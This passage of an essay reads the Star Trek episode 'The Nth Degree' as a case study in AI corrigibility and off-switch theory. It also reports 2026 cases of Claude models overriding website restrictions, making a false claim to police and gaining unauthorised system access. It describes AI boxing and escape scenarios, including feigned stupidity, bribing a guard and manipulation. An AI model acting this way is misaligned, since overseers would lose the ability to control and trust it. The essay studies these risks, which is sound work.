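Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out well or badly. They also prove that if the machine is certain, waiting is best only when the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates a preference. In that model, if the human is fallible, the machine will leave its off switch alone only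 if it is uncertain.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler a button to shut it off, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is performing.

Barclay seems to see himself as the car. He says he perceives the universe as a single equation and adds, "I understand… everything." He also compares the crew to children. If both beliefs were true, he would have no reason to wait for Picard's approval. But he mistakenly assumes that understanding the universe tells him what the crew want. In the game, the uncertainty is about the human's preferences, and an order to stop is evidence about them. Barclay treats Picard's orders and Troi's warning as evidence only that the crew are afraid.

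Lynch points out that Barclay's belief in his great purpose proves correct, but the crew could not have known that. Someone who was certain but wrong would have said much the same things, so Barclay's confidence gave them no reason to trust him.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision about the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn about the preferences from that source and then decide for itself.

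Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagine a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off if the programmers wanted to stop it from drugging them. It would accept correction about what satisfies people because that helps it maximise satisfaction, but it would not accept that this was the wrong goal.

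### Was the crew simply afraid of a clever man?

In the comments on DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch, the *Star Trek* novelist Christopher L. Bennett objects that the crew unfairly turn on Barclay just because he has become smarter. He thinks this repeats the science-fiction cliché that great intelligence makes people cold and dangerous. He also finds Barclay's behaviour inconsistent, because a man who could flirt well and move an audience would have seen that his colleagues were frightened and known how to reassure them.

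Other viewers replied that the crew had more to worry about than Barclay's intelligence. An unknown alien device had changed him, and nobody could tell whether he was still acting for himself. One commenter thought it a little hypocritical even to consider confining him when Data moves freely about the ship despite his own record, but noted that Barclay was under alien influence. Another argued that the main danger with such a person is that he will decide he knows best, as Barclay does.

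The replies are stronger on the first point. Picard gives Barclay the benefit of the doubt when Riker wants to confine him, and turns against him only after Barclay has taken the ship's computer and refuses to give it back. Bennett has a better case about reassurance, since Barclay's attempt to win Troi over is surprisingly clumsy for a man who had recently moved Crusher to tears. But a more charming Barclay would have been harder to control. If he had calmed everyone down, La Forge might never have started on the bypass, and the ship would still have gone wherever Barclay wanted. This is one reason Soares and colleagues list manipulation alongside resistance to shutdown.

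### Claude's unintended actions in 2026

AI systems in 2026 sometimes override limits people have set, but on a far smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a police department about a homicide and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," although it had no such information.

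Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world effects and considered them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers the July disclosure. Several models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

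Like Barclay at the reactors, the models were trying to finish a job. In its September assessment, Anthropic called their actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models never departed from their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. They did not hide evidence or try to coordinate with other agents. More worryingly, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions.

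None of these incidents was a takeover, because the models did not gain control of the systems that Anthropic uses to run and restrict them. The company could still examine what they had done, notify the agencies and change how it ran its tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Picard could have restricted Barclay in a similar way before the reactor emergency, by keeping him at work on the telescope and denying him access to the ship's main computer.

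## The Cytherians and the friendly ending

When the Enterprise comes out of the distortion near the centre of the galaxy, the computer obeys the crew again. A giant head with white hair and a beard appears on the bridge and begins listing what it sees, including "bipedal locomotion". Picard identifies himself and his ship, and the head adds, "Hierarchical collective command structure." Then Barclay, no longer connected to the computer, walks in and explains who the visitor is.

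### The probe's purpose

The head belongs to a Cytherian, whose people explore the galaxy without leaving home. They built the probe to reprogram any machines it found so that they would travel to the Cytherians. According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch, the probe tried this on the computers of the Argus Array and the shuttle, but the technology was incompatible, and both computers failed. Barclay's brain was easier to reprogram, and through him the Cytherians took over the *Enterprise*'s computer.

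Picard expects scholars will need decades to study what the crew learn in ten days with the Cytherians. After Barclay returns to normal, he says he feels "smaller".

In the last scene, as Memory Alpha describes it, La Forge asks Barclay to help with a level 3 diagnostic, the job Barclay had pretended to be doing while he installed the bypass. Troi takes Barclay for the walk in the ship's arboretum that she had turned down when he was a genius. On the way, he stops at a game of three-dimensional chess, moves a piece and announces checkmate in nine moves. Troi says she didn't know he played, and he says he doesn't. The Cytherians either left something behind or could not remove everything, and the characters don't seem worried about which it was.

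### Whose goal was it?

The great purpose Barclay believed in turns out to be the Cytherians'. He never mentioned that anyone was waiting at the ship's destination, and probably did not know.

It is unclear how much of Barclay's motivation came from the probe. Memory Alpha's article on the Cytherians mentions only that the probe gave him the knowledge he needed for the journey. That knowledge might well make an engineer on a ship of exploration want to try the trip, but it does not explain why he would not wait for permission, which Picard might have given after a few tests. One of DeCandido's readers wondered whether Barclay thought of the crew as children or the Cytherians had programmed him to think so. Barclay could not have found out by examining his own feelings, because a wish the probe had planted would have felt like any other wish.

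This makes Barclay's openness less useful to the crew. They could ask him what he wanted, get an honest answer and still not learn where he was taking them. People who question an AI system about its goals face a similar difficulty. Training shaped those goals, and a sincere answer can still be wrong if the system doesn't know them well.

It helped that Barclay could finish the goal installed in him. Once the ship arrived, he had no further reason to keep control of the computer. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible would never finish, so it would always have a reason to keep control.

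### How the aliens became friendly

Memory Alpha, citing the *Star Trek: The Next Generation Companion*, reports that the Cytherians were more malevolent in earlier drafts, and that the staff changed this to avoid the common hostage plot. Legato recalled that he received the final scene only on the day of shooting. TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* combines these accounts, reporting that a rewrite delivered that day replaced a plot in which the aliens held Barclay hostage. TrekCore gives no source, and the *Companion*'s account is consistent with the aliens having become friendly earlier.

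DeCandido gives another reason, quoting Ronald D. Moore, a writer on the series, as saying that *Star Trek V* was "the absolute last thing" the staff wanted to remind anyone of. In that 1989 film, an earlier Enterprise travels to the centre of the galaxy and meets a giant head that looks like an elderly man and proves hostile. One of DeCandido's readers asked where the quotation came from, because Memory Alpha's editors had deleted it for lack of a source. It may be genuine, but the staff do not seem to have tried hard to avoid the comparison. The finished episode still has the centre of the galaxy and the giant head, which Legato suggested because he thought a man on a screen would be an anticlimax.

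Both reasons are about other stories, not about how a species with such powers would probably behave. The rest of the plot works equally well with hostile aliens. The same probe could have changed Barclay in the same way, and he could have delivered the ship to captors. Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, so a crew member who thought before the jump that friends and captors were equally likely had little reason to change that view. Barclay's gentleness might have offered some comfort, but he could have been just as gentle in the hostile version, where he would have been a victim too.

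### A good outcome and a good bet

So when James Hunt remarks in Den of Geek that the crew would basically have died in less benevolent circumstances, he is describing something close to an episode the writers nearly made. His remark also separates whether the journey turned out well from whether it was worth risking, a distinction that a happy ending tends to blur.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such a journey has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. Its average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so it would be a terrible idea even though nine crews in ten would come home pleased. The chance of disaster would have to fall to about 1 percent for the journey to break even.

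With other numbers, going would be the better choice. If the gain were 10,000, the average would be +8,900. Barclay expected to do great things for humanity, so he may have seen it that way. But nobody on the ship knew the chances or the stakes, and Barclay took the risk on behalf of a thousand people who had not agreed to it.

The crew learns little from a safe return about the risk they ran. Someone might think it equally likely that such journeys succeed 90 percent of the time or 99.9 percent of the time. One success would multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, raising that person's confidence in it from 50 percent to about 53 percent. One disaster would instead cut it to about 1 percent.

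### Were the Cytherians benign?

Several viewers have doubted that the Cytherians deserve much credit for the outcome. One of DeCandido's readers questioned whether it is ethical to program human brains at all, and pointed out that damaging the array's reactors could have killed many people if the station had had a crew. The reader added that such clever beings could surely build a probe that checked for compatibility first. Another reader could not see why a probe on a peaceful mission would chase the Enterprise until the crew had to destroy it or die. According to StarTrek.com's official summary, reproduced in TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, the probe was indeed giving off a dangerously high level of energy, and the crew could not escape it. The second reader suspected that the writers wanted some suspense. That probably explains the scene, but it doesn't excuse the Cytherians within the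 story.

In their defence, the Cytherians designed the probe for machines, and the damage came from a technical mismatch. The array had no crew, and once Barclay arrived, the Cytherians undid the change to him and sent everyone home. The script's notes, quoted on Memory Alpha, describe the alien as "an odd combination of intense curiosity, lightheartedness, quickness and benevolence", so the makers almost certainly wanted viewers to think the Cytherians meant well. Their methods were still unsafe. Intense curiosity and lightheartedness are worrying in anyone who experiments on other people's reactors, and a more careful designer would have stopped the probe from moving on to a brain when the computers failed.

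The objection about consent is harder to answer. Picard can accept or refuse the exchange of knowledge, but Barclay has no say in becoming a genius, and the episode never shows anyone asking whether he wants his old mind back. The Prime Directive forbids the Federation, the alliance of planets that the Enterprise serves, from interfering with less advanced cultures. In the comments on DeCandido's piece, Christopher L. Bennett argues that the rule's basic idea is to respect other people's right to make their own choices. By that standard, the Cytherians are wrong to reprogram Barclay without his consent, although the ten days of exchange are fine.

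In a later licensed novel, *Takedown*, a renegade Cytherian uses the same technique to enhance eight diplomats and programs them to attack communication outposts, according to Memory Alpha. The renegade hopes that the resulting hostility will persuade the other Cytherians to stay isolated. Picard and Riker expose the plan and help the Cytherians set clearer limits on how they deal with other species. The novel is not part of the official continuity, but its author evidently thought that the original Cytherians needed some limits.

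### Gary Mitchell

*Star Trek* had already told a similar story with a much darker ending. In the original series episode "Where No Man Has Gone Before" (1966), an energy barrier at the edge of the galaxy gives an officer named Gary Mitchell telepathy, the power to move objects with his mind and a rapidly growing intellect. Spock, the first officer, urges Captain Kirk to maroon Mitchell or kill him while he still can. Kirk is slow to agree, and Mitchell kills a crewman before Kirk manages to kill him. Elizabeth Dehner, a psychiatrist going through the same change, dies after helping Kirk.

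Michelle Erica Green, reviewing the episode for TrekToday, finds Barclay a much less terrifying near-god than those two, which she thinks makes the episode less frightening. She also notes that Troi, unlike Dehner, feels no temptation when Barclay approaches godhood. Mitchell is more typical. Doux Reviews observes that stories of this kind usually make the enhanced person cold, and more often malevolent than kind.

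Riker's suggestion that Picard confine Barclay is a milder version of Spock's advice about Mitchell. Both officers had to judge an unfamiliar mind early, while they could still restrain it. Mitchell had shown more menace by the time Spock spoke up, but Spock looks wise and Riker a little harsh largely because the writers went on to make Mitchell, and not Barclay, a killer.

### Messages that act on their receivers

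Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, ask whether people could make a dangerous message from extraterrestrials safe before reading it, and mention an alien probe as one way such a message could arrive. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, so that only its meaning could do harm. But a long technical message requires a computer, and parts of it may be programs. If the senders compressed it, for instance, somebody has to run the code they sent for unpacking it.

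Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an AI that offers to serve as a "galactic library". Its receivers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power, or makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out. With an invented chance of 1 percent a year, the probability of escape within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and within five centuries it is over 99 percent. The argument assumes that the chance never shrinks towards zero and that nobody ends the experiment.

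Hippke and Learned conclude that people can only destroy a complex message or accept the risk of reading it. They still "strongly encourage" reading it, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large. They at least judge the bet before anyone knows the outcome. But they give no figures, and when the possible loss is human extinction, whether the bet is worth taking depends heavily on how small the risk is.

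Barclay and La Forge never get that choice. They are still scanning the probe when it reprograms Barclay, and La Forge escapes only because of his VISOR. The Cytherians sent almost nothing but code, which Hippke and Learned recommend that people leave out of their own messages to the stars, sending things like plain text, pictures and music instead.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reverses the roles in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short parable in which the receivers are cleverer than the senders. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars changing brightness, one each second. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a single frame of a moving picture. The next frame comes ten years later. From these frames they work out the physics of the senders' world and conclude that their own universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer.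 The senders are slow and not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too, talk the senders into giving them internet access, and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for microscopic machines. The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans in the parable stand for an AI that thinks much faster than the people who built it. The Cytherians take the same risk as the senders when they give a stranger great ability and bring him to their home, but they can still undo what they did to Barclay. The parable also shows why good behaviour may be poor evidence of good intentions, since the humans seem harmless for as long as they need to.

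Early in the parable, people dismiss warnings about the data, arguing that anything able to move stars could kill them anyway. The Enterprise crew might have found the same thought reassuring. But Hippke and Learned point out that sending a malicious message takes fewer resources than sending a fleet of battleships. Aliens who never leave home might be able to harm strangers only through what they send, so the absence of an attack would not show that they were friendly.

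### What a story can show

Yudkowsky had already warned in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) against treating stories as evidence. A forecaster can spread probability over many possible futures, but a storyteller must choose one and fill in the details. Audiences then treat that future like a case from history. When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, for example, people would ask whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

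One of his examples comes from *Star Trek* itself. He thinks viewers who have seen the Borg, a cold, brutal people who are part machine, expect any link between brain and computer to make its user cold as well. The Borg are fictional, so they aren't evidence of what such a link would do. The same is true of Barclay, who has one and stays friendly.

Weekly television also distorts the story. A real intelligence explosion would probably have more lasting effects, but the following week's episode needed the usual ship with the usual technology. Some of DeCandido's readers wondered why nobody uses Barclay's discoveries again, even in *Star Trek: Voyager*, a later series about a crew stranded far from home who could have used a 30,000-light-year shortcut.

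Yudkowsky objects even to using films as a starting point for discussion, because they narrow the possibilities people consider. Yet he wrote a parable himself the following year. The parable works because readers can check its main point without believing its story about flickering stars. Each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and the people in the parable learn far less than that limit allows.

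"The Nth Degree" can be useful in a similar way if viewers ask what Picard knew at each stage and what he could still have done about it. The episode has enough detail to support these questions. Viewers can also pause just before the ship enters the distortion and write down why they expect friends or captors on the other side. Many of their reasons will probably come from knowing how *Star Trek* episodes usually end.
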